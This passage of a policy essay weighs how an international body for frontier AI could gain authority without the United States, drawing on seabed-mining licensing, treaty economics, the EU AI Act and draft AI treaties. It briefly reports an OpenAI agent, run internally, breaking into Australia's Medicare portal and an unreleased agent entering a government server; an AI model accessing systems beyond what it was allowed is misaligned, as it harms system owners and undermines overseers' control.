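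Two days later the Council extended NORI's contract by five years (International Seabed Authority, 2026). Critics objected that TMC was keeping its international rights while trying to mine some of the same seabed without international permission. Greenpeace said data NORI had collected under its contract had informed the American applications. France, Germany and several other countries accepted the extension but said it did not limit what the Authority could do if the inquiry found a breach.

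The Council had good reason to keep the two matters apart, because nobody had established a breach and refusing the extension would have looked like premature punishment. But the delay favours TMC, because the Council gave the commission until the end of its second 2027 session to supply the information that contractors need to answer its questions, and TMC USA could have an American permit before the inquiry ends. Terminating a contract would take even longer, because the convention allows it only if a contractor commits serious violations persistently and wilfully despite warnings, or defies a binding ruling, and the contractor can go to court first.

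Member states agree that the Authority alone may regulate this mining, but they disagree about what it should do. Forty-six support a moratorium or pause, mainly because scientists know little about deep-seabed life. China wants the mining rules finished. Naoero and Tonga have defended handling NORI's extension under the ordinary rules. African governments, Russia and China objected that American applications overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres reserved for the Enterprise.

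The United States attended the July session as a non-member and invited other countries to comment on the applications. Its representatives said that it had so far announced only that it had received applications, and that this did not indicate any position on granting a licence. Their account was incomplete if NOAA had already certified an application in May, though NOAA had not approved any mining.

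### Does the ban bind a non-member?

The United States bases its argument on the freedom of the high seas. States have long been free to fish, sail and lay cables in international waters without anyone's permission. The United States argues that mining is another such use, and that a treaty cannot take this freedom away from a state that never joined it. The 1980 law also disclaims any sovereignty over the seabed, so the United States says it is regulating its own citizens, not claiming territory.

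The opposing argument is that the ban on unilateral claims has become customary law. In 1970 the UN General Assembly, with the United States in favour, voted 108 to none to declare the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind. Most of the world has since joined a convention that forbids "any" state or company from acquiring seabed minerals outside its rules and bars members from recognising rights acquired that way. Mining also differs from fishing because nodules take millions of years to form, so a company that takes them permanently deprives everyone else of them.

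The United States can reply that it objected before the rule became custom and has kept objecting, which generally exempts a state from the rule. Its vote in 1970 and its signature of the 1994 agreement weaken that reply but do not refute it. The argument from customary law seems strongest against claims to own the seabed. It seems weaker as support for the Authority's exclusive right to issue licences, because only a treaty could create the Authority.

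A non-member may have environmental duties regardless of who wins that argument. *The plume carries no flag* (Mathlouthi, 2026) argues that customary international law requires the United States to prevent pollution, take due care and assess the effects of mining beforehand. Machines on the seabed would stir up sediment that could drift from an American licence area into one licensed by the Authority. Mathlouthi also uses the term "referential arbitrage" for a state leaving an institution while remaining bound by rules that refer to that institution's standards. The Authority has not adopted its mining rules, so the standard that should limit American permits is still incomplete.

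No court can give a binding answer without American consent. The Authority's Council could ask the chamber for an advisory opinion, an option members discussed in July.

### Choosing between two licences

TMC is keeping both options open. It has subsidiaries under three flags, and it can pursue whichever system lets it mine first.

| | The Authority's contract | The US permit |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Member states and the companies they sponsor | US citizens and companies |
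| Commercial mining | Rules unfinished after 12 years of drafting | Rules in force, first permit pending |
| Protection from rivals | Excludes other companies from member states | Excludes other American companies |
| Sharing revenue with other countries | Required, at rates not yet agreed | None since the tax lapsed in 1990 |
| Where the company can sue | Seabed Disputes Chamber | US federal courts |

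An international body that licensed frontier AI could face the same competition. Suppose it required nine months of testing before a developer could train a very large model, and the United States, as a non-member, required three. Developers would have a reason to choose the American licence. A faster licence can still provide some scrutiny, since American law lets the public comment on seabed mining applications and sue NOAA. But NOAA is part of the Commerce Department, and Noble told the conference that its mandate includes helping business, which may make the agency reluctant to refuse a permit.

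AI developers could also copy TMC's corporate structure. One subsidiary could obtain an international licence and the reputation that comes with it, while another trained a riskier model under American rules. The founders of a licensing body could make each licence depend on the conduct of the whole corporate group, and decide at the start what data the companies may share. The Authority is trying to enforce something similar through contracts it wrote before anyone had a rival licence. Its members are still negotiating what a parent company should be liable for.

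The Authority's slowness helped create its competitor. TMC turned to the United States while the mining rules were still unfinished, and faster decisions might have kept the company within the Authority's system. The 46 governments that want a pause would answer that the Authority exists to be cautious, and that a regulator should not approve a mine just because another country might approve it.

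An international licence can still be worth more to a company, mainly because it gives a stronger legal claim to the minerals. If the United States licensed a site, a Chinese company with a contract from the Authority could claim the same nodules, and an American court could not stop it. Lockheed Martin, the American defence company, long held US seabed licences, but it also obtained contracts from the Authority through its British subsidiary. In 2012 Lockheed's chief executive urged the Senate to ratify the convention, arguing that investors would need clear legal rights before spending billions.

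Buyers and processors have similar reasons to care. TMC says it is considering processing plants overseas. A plant in a member state would handle minerals whose American title that state has promised not to recognise. That state's government could ban the imports, or a competitor could go to court. TMC USA also depends on Allseas, a Swiss-Dutch offshore company, for mining equipment. Greenpeace argues that member states must stop companies under their control from taking part, which would require Switzerland and the Netherlands to stop Allseas.

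Ports and insurers could add to the pressure. A member state could refuse to let ships unload American-licensed nodules. Under British law, a marine insurance policy carries an implied promise that the voyage is lawful, so an insurer might dispute a claim. No court has decided whether mining without the Authority's permission would break that promise. Lenders would have to consider these risks. Perera argues that financing will depend more on whether processors and buyers recognise the American permit than on estimates of how much metal is on the seabed.

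None of this pressure is automatic, and the United States could offset much of it. American ports could receive the ore, American plants could eventually process it, and the government could buy the metal for its defence stockpile. The American alternative would be stronger still for AI developers, because their computing power, investors and many of their customers are already in the United States. Access to foreign markets would therefore matter more to them than recognition of a licence.

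## Whether an AI body can have authority without the United States

An AI body has authority if its findings or rulings are accepted and acted on. Other countries have kept a criminal court, a seabed regulator and a system for trade appeals running without the United States, but those institutions deal mostly with matters outside American control. Most frontier AI is under American control, so a body for frontier AI would find it harder to have authority without the United States.

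### What only Americans have

The UN panel's figures for AI supercomputers, 75% of performance in the United States and 15% in China, match the March 2025 figures in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025). A newer estimate, from the research group Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, is based on customs records and covers AI chips more broadly. By this estimate, since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

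The Chinese share is the less certain of the two. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat figures for China as lower bounds because so little is public. Smuggling is one reason for the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's AI computing power.

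National shares of computing power can also change quickly. Pilz and colleagues estimated China's share at about 20% in early 2019 and 40% in early 2022, though they suspect that thin data exaggerated the rise. World capacity has more than tripled every year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Founders who allocated votes or duties by computing power would have to revise them often.

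Ownership of AI computing power is at least as concentrated as its location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But Epoch AI also found that frontier developers do not use most of the world's AI chips, so a country's share of chips is only a rough guide to its share of dangerous models.

A better guide is where developers train their models. The United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train the frontier models in one Epoch AI database, which covers only selected models, according to a chart by the writer Dror Poleg. The American companies also earn far more from AI, with China's six leading AI firms making about a tenth as much from it as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

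Chinese developers are not far behind in capability, however. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues guessed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025) that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, they thought a developer somewhere else would catch up in a couple of years. An AI body with neither country as a member would therefore regulate companies well behind the frontier.

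The developers' information may matter more to a review body than their chips. Only the developer knows which dangerous abilities its staff found in an unreleased model, what its AI agents did during internal tests, and what the company changed afterwards. Cloud companies know how much computing power a customer bought but often not what the customer trained with it. A body without American cooperation could buy chips and hire experts, but it would still need this information from the developers.

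### How many states will hold a treaty together

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett examined how many states will keep a treaty when nobody can force them to. In a simple version of his model, ten identical states each decide whether to restrain a harmful activity. A state that does so gives up 3.5 units of benefit. Every state, including those that do nothing, gains 1 unit for each state that restrains itself.

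| States restraining themselves | Result for each of them | Result for each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | none left |

Three states cannot sustain a treaty, because each gains 3 but loses 3.5 and would do better to leave. Adding a fourth state makes the treaty sustainable, because each then comes out 0.5 ahead. If one of the four left, the other three would be at a net loss and would abandon the treaty too, so the state that left first would get nothing instead of 0.5.

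A fifth state already gains 4 from the others' restraint without paying anything. If it joined, it would gain 5 but pay 3.5, leaving only 1.5, so it stays out. The other five outsiders do the same for the same reason. The ten states end up with a net total of 26, compared with 65 if all had joined. Barrett concluded that treaties of this kind attract many members mainly when there is little to gain from cooperating.

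Now suppose that one of the ten states accounts for three quarters of the activity and the other nine share the rest equally. Restraint by all ten is still worth 10 to each state, but restraint by the nine is worth only 2.5. If each of the nine still gives up 3.5 by restraining itself, each ends up 1 worse off even when all nine take part, so they have no reason to sign a treaty. If the amount each gives up shrinks in proportion to its activity, it falls to slightly less than 1. Each would then gain about 1.5 if all nine took part, and a treaty among four of them would leave each member only slightly better off.

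Some duties in an AI treaty would be easy for the nine to accept and others hard. A country without a frontier developer gives up little by promising not to train a dangerous model, but it would give up a great deal if it stopped using American models.

The large state's choice also depends on its costs. If they grew with its activity, they would exceed 26 while its benefits would be at most 10, and it would never join. If its costs were only 3.5, its own restraint would bring it a benefit of 7.5, so it would have reason to act even without a treaty. Trump, who wants to keep a large lead, evidently thinks the United States is closer to the first case. Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that the race endangers every nation, and if he is right, the United States is closer to the second.

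The model is simplified. States choose once, between full restraint and none, and cannot pay one another to join. It also assumes that benefits add up steadily, whereas one developer that lost control of a very capable AI system might undo everybody else's restraint. In that case, a treaty among the nine would achieve less than the model predicts. A body that only shared test results could do better than the model predicts, because two governments can learn from each other's tests regardless of who else takes part.

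Penalties for staying out would change the result most. In the original version, any outsider saves 2.5 by staying out, because restraint would cost it 3.5 and gain it only 1. It would join if the members' trade restrictions cost it more than 2.5. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries outside it, and every UN member eventually joined. But the United States was an early supporter of that treaty, so the case is poor evidence of how it would react to trade restrictions against it.

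### Wide membership and shallow duties

Founders can also get more members by asking less of them. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that governments comply with most of their treaties because most treaties require little beyond what governments would have done anyway. They measured a treaty's depth by how much it changes what governments would otherwise have done. The New Delhi declaration on AI, with 92 endorsers and only voluntary projects, has almost no depth by this measure.

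In a 1998 article the three argued for starting with the states most willing to cooperate and admitting others later, so that reluctant states could not weaken the original rules. This favours starting an AI body without the United States. By their definition of depth, however, a strict ban on dangerous training would be shallow among countries where nobody does such training, because it would change almost nothing. Rules on which models companies may sell in those countries would be deeper, because they could change what people there use and what developers have to disclose.

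### Conditions on market access

The United States uses access to its market to enforce international standards. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works in aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments oversee air safety, but it does not ban airlines. If the US aviation regulator finds that a country falls short of the organization's standards, the regulator can ban that country's airlines from flying to the United States.

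The European Union's AI Act could work in a similar way. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations poses systemic risk. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce any risks found, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. A fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $50 billion in annual sales, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. The company can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, so a court outside the United States already has binding jurisdiction over part of frontier AI for companies that sell in Europe.

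Some evidence suggests that American developers will comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, though Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Trager and colleagues note that companies such as Apple and Google had earlier adopted the EU's privacy rules to keep their access to the market, and that these rules influenced regulation in at least 120 countries.

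In early December, the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, so it might not have covered the OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal, because the company was running that agent internally. The Commission must protect trade secrets, and it may share confidential information with foreign regulators only under confidentiality agreements, so an international body could not assume it would see what the Commission learned.

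A developer can also avoid a market's rules by not releasing its models there. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold a new model from the EU because the rules were too unpredictable. If several developers did the same, Europeans would lack tools their competitors had, and the Commission might face the pressure instead of the companies.

The US government has resisted such conditions before. In 2012 the EU began to charge airlines for their emissions on flights to and from Europe. Congress passed a law that let the transport secretary forbid American airlines to comply, and China and India also objected. The EU suspended the charge for intercontinental flights that November. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. The Commerce Department acted more directly in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to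 cut off foreign users from its newest models.

Threatening to restrict market access is still the strongest option for countries acting without the United States, because developers need foreign revenue to help pay for computing power. But it works best for the EU, and a small country would have to join a larger group to make the threat credible. Members of an AI body could agree to require the same tests and accept one another's results. A developer would then pay for only one set of tests, and would lose many markets at once if it refused them.

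### Companies that take part on their own

American companies could cooperate with an international body that their government had not joined. In 2024 the British and American government institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, see these tests as evidence that public bodies in different countries can audit models together. In November 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed the Paris Call, which commits them to support independent evaluation.

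How much such a body could learn would depend on its access to the models. Evaluators with black-box access can only use a model as a customer would, while those with white-box access can also examine the numbers inside it and retrain it, for example to test whether it can do something dangerous that it normally refuses to do. Scholefield and colleagues cite the concern that government institutes may get white-box access only to models developed in their own country, and conclude that governments would need to accept one another's results. A body without the United States would therefore depend on companies granting unusually generous access or on results that an American institute chose to share.

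A company can also limit or end voluntary access when the findings become embarrassing. Even after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let outside researchers examine only one week of records. A contract would secure access more firmly than a promise. For instance, a developer could agree in advance to give the body certain logs after a serious incident and to pay a fixed sum if it refused.

The contract could send disputes to arbitration. The United States and more than 170 other countries belong to the New York Convention of 1958, which requires national courts to enforce most foreign arbitration awards. An American judge could therefore order a company to pay an award even if the United States had never joined the AI body. But the United States applies the convention only to commercial disputes, and judges can refuse to enforce awards that violate public policy. The arrangement would also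 bind only the companies that signed, which are likely to be the ones regulators worry about least.

The US government could stop even a willing company from cooperating with the body. Export controls can cover technical information as well as goods, so the Commerce Department might require a licence before a company let foreign inspectors examine a model's weights. Sanctions on the body, like those on the International Criminal Court, could bar American companies from dealing with it at all. Voluntary participation is therefore a good way to learn about incidents and test methods while the US government tolerates it, but a poor basis for rulings against the companies taking part.

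### Chips, machines and data centres abroad

The United States has most of the computing power but depends on other countries for some of the hardware. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits on chips, and South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory. In theory, these countries could refuse to supply any country that rejected inspections.

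In practice, the United States has more control over the chip supply chain than the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan or South Korea. ASML's machines contain American parts, American companies design most of the chips, and US export rules reach some foreign products made with American technology. In 2019 the Dutch government gave in to US pressure and kept ASML's most advanced machines from China. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea also rely on the United States for their defence. The Netherlands endorsed the September call for an international institution, but Japan and South Korea did not, and both helped found the American-led Pax Silica. Taiwan is not a UN member and might not be able to join a body created through the UN.

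The United States would also be a harder target than China. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruption of the chip supply as the United States. If the United States retaliated by withholding chips, the members could not get enough from China instead. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

Experience with China suggests that a ban on chips would be evaded too. According to Epoch AI, investigators have found restricted chips on sale there, based on interviews, sale contracts and photographs. A ban can still slow a country down, and Epoch AI expects export controls to limit Huawei's growth. But the governments imposing a ban would have to enforce it together for years, and Washington would have many ways to divide them.

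American data centres abroad are a more realistic target. Pilz and colleagues note that AI supercomputers sometimes have foreign owners. Epoch AI's May 2025 list of planned sites included a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI. The United Arab Emirates endorsed the September call and could require by law that its data centres admit inspectors. The inspectors could check how much computing power each customer used and ask for records of large training runs. The United States could respond by making chip exports conditional on keeping inspectors out, and a company could move sensitive work back to the United States. Host governments would have more influence if they all adopted the same requirement, because companies would have fewer places to move to.

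### Courts and insurers

National courts could use a review body's findings without US permission. A new EU product liability directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. A person who makes a plausible claim for injury can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

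Suppose an AI system sold to hospitals gave a patient in Spain a dangerous dose of medicine. A review body's report that the model often ignored safety limits could help the patient show that the claim was plausible. The developer would then have to disclose its records or risk losing the case, so the body's finding would have some force even if the body could not demand the records itself. But only individuals can claim under the directive, so it would not help the hospital or a government whose server an unreleased agent had entered. The report would also have to withstand cross-examination, and a body that had never had access to the model might struggle to produce one that could.

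Congress could protect companies' assets in the United States with a law on AI similar to the one it passed in 2010, which told American courts not to enforce foreign libel judgments that fell short of American protections for free speech. Such a law would not protect money that companies hold in Europe, and large developers earn too much there to keep all of it out of reach.

Insurers could use the body's findings to set prices. A hospital insuring its use of AI might pay less if the body's evaluators had tested the model, which would give the hospital a reason to press the developer for a test. In late 2025 several large insurers asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some business policies, and wider exclusions would make cover for tested models more valuable. But insurance would influence developers through their customers, and it would do least about the danger that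 most worries the UN panel, a loss of control so severe that no insurer could pay for the damage.

The US government would find it hard to stop insurers in London or Zurich from reading a public report, but it could stop American insurers from relying on one, or sanction the body that wrote it. European courts and insurers could keep using reports already published, though a foreign insurer with American business might decide that offering a discount based on them was not worth the risk.

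### What draft treaties do about outsiders

Proposals for AI treaties differ in how much they depend on the United States taking part. Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. National regulators would license developers, large training projects and data centres, and the organization would check whether the regulators were doing their job. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified country, and could refuse to export chips to that country.

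To make enforcement more reliable, Trager and colleagues would require a country to put the trade restrictions into its own law before it could be certified. Governments usually have to find the will to punish a country that breaks an agreement, but under this condition the restrictions would apply unless governments agreed to change the rules. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of one important country could set off a series of others.

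If the United States were the uncertified country, the import ban would affect much more than chatbots. A German carmaker that used an American model to write its software might be unable to sell cars in France. Members would probably create so many exceptions that the ban would have little effect. Limiting the ban at first to frontier models and services built directly on them would make more sense. The scheme is suited to a situation where the United States is a member and the countries that refuse to join are small.

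Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which government institutes would audit models above a computing threshold during development. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the country concerned would have to pause development. Scholefield and colleagues write that the parties "would need to include the US and China" for the treaty to be effective. Their recommendations leave enforcement to the parties and contain no dispute procedure or rules on trade with non-members. If an American institute thought a model safe and a British one did not, the recommendations would not settle which view prevailed.

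The most drastic text comes from people connected to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants to stop work towards AI far more capable than people. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published by If Anyone Builds It, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and create an agency to track chips and monitor their use. The drafters say they are not experts in international law and offer the text as an illustration.

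Under the draft's dispute article, a party that suspects another of cheating first asks for an explanation. The accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to clarify. If that fails, the matter goes to an Executive Council of 15 governments, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The Council decides by majority, and no member has a veto. It can order more monitoring, make a country give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. The draft does not stop an accused government from voting on its own case. This process is quicker than a court, but a country that lost could reasonably say that its rivals had judged it.

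Under the draft treaty, countries that have not joined are presumptively barred from buying AI chips or the equipment to make them. The draft also lets parties use sabotage or military force as a last resort against anyone building superintelligence, including in countries that have not joined. A treaty cannot take away a non-party's right to treat such an attack as an act of war. The threat is not credible against the United States, a nuclear power with the world's largest military budget. Leaving the treaty would also be hard, because a party that withdrew would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters before its one-year notice period ended.

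Scher and colleagues at MIRI come closer to admitting how much such a plan depends on the United States and China. In their version, these two countries are the first members of the Executive Council and lead a coalition. Other countries join because of the pair's influence, and holdouts face sanctions if necessary.

| Draft | What outsiders face | Who settles disputes | If the United States stayed out |
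|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Limits on imports of AI goods and exports of chips | The organization certifies countries, and members enforce | Members could start, but full import limits would hurt them badly |
| Scholefield and colleagues | No rule | No procedure, and each party enforces | Ineffective, by the proposal's own account |
| If Anyone Builds It | Presumed denial of chips and equipment, and force as a last resort | A council of 15 governments, by majority | Members would need to cut off the largest user of AI chips |

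None of the three sends disputes to independent judges, so if the founders of an AI body want a tribunal, they will have to design that part themselves. They could start modestly by letting a country appeal against losing its certificate.

### Starting, waiting or weakening the terms

Waiting for the United States has some advantages. A treaty with American membership would cover most frontier developers from the start, and its inspectors could examine the most important models. The science of evaluating models would also have time to improve. Scholefield and colleagues report that nobody yet knows how to make evaluations valid, reliable and comprehensive, and that Britain's AI Security Institute says evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A body that started certifying models now might give buyers false confidence.

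But nobody knows how long the wait would be. Requiring American ratification before a treaty could take effect would give the United States the kind of veto that has kept the nuclear test ban treaty from entering into force. Verification may also become harder in the meantime. Scher and colleagues warn that chips may spread and supply bottlenecks loosen, making secret training projects harder to find.

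A treaty with modest duties that includes the United States might improve more models than a strict treaty without it. This argument for weakening the terms depends on the United States joining. European governments accepted lighter duties for companies in the Council of Europe's convention on AI, but the United States has not ratified it. Industrial countries rewrote the seabed mining rules in 1994 to meet American objections, but the Senate never voted on them. Future negotiators could offer a concession that takes effect only for countries that ratify by a certain date. If the United States then stayed out, the other members would keep the stricter terms.

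Some concessions would also weaken an AI body less than others. Trager and colleagues suggest that national regulators, not international staff, should deal directly with companies, which would protect trade secrets. They also suggest reserving seats on the governing board for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. Either change might reassure an American administration without reducing what developers must report. An exemption for anything a government calls national security would weaken the body far more, because it could cover the most capable models.

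Starting without the United States looks better than either alternative, provided the members choose tasks they can do without it. They could require reports of AI incidents that affect their territory, use common tests for models sold in their markets, and inspect data centres they host. They should avoid licensing training runs, since American developers could rely on a faster licence at home, and banning chip exports, since they probably could not sustain a ban. A smaller body might also help later negotiations. Trager and colleagues point out that an agreement among a few states gives them an alternative if wider talks fail, which makes it harder for a reluctant government to insist on weaker terms.

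The founders would still have to decide whether to admit China. If China joined without the United States, it would be the only member with major frontier developers, and American officials would have new evidence for their claim that authoritarian governments want to use such bodies against the United States. If neither joined, the remaining countries would have about 18% of the world's AI computing power by Epoch AI's figures, some of it owned by American companies. They would be negotiating mainly as customers, so their strongest threat would be to stop buying. The founders could open membership to both countries on the same terms, including inspections, and let neither take a leading role until it had accepted those terms.

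A body that started this way would also need to prepare for the United States to join under one president and leave under another. The World Health Organization had to make deep budget cuts after the American withdrawal. The founders of an AI body could limit any one country's share of the budget from the start, and keep copies of their tests and records on computers that no single member controls.
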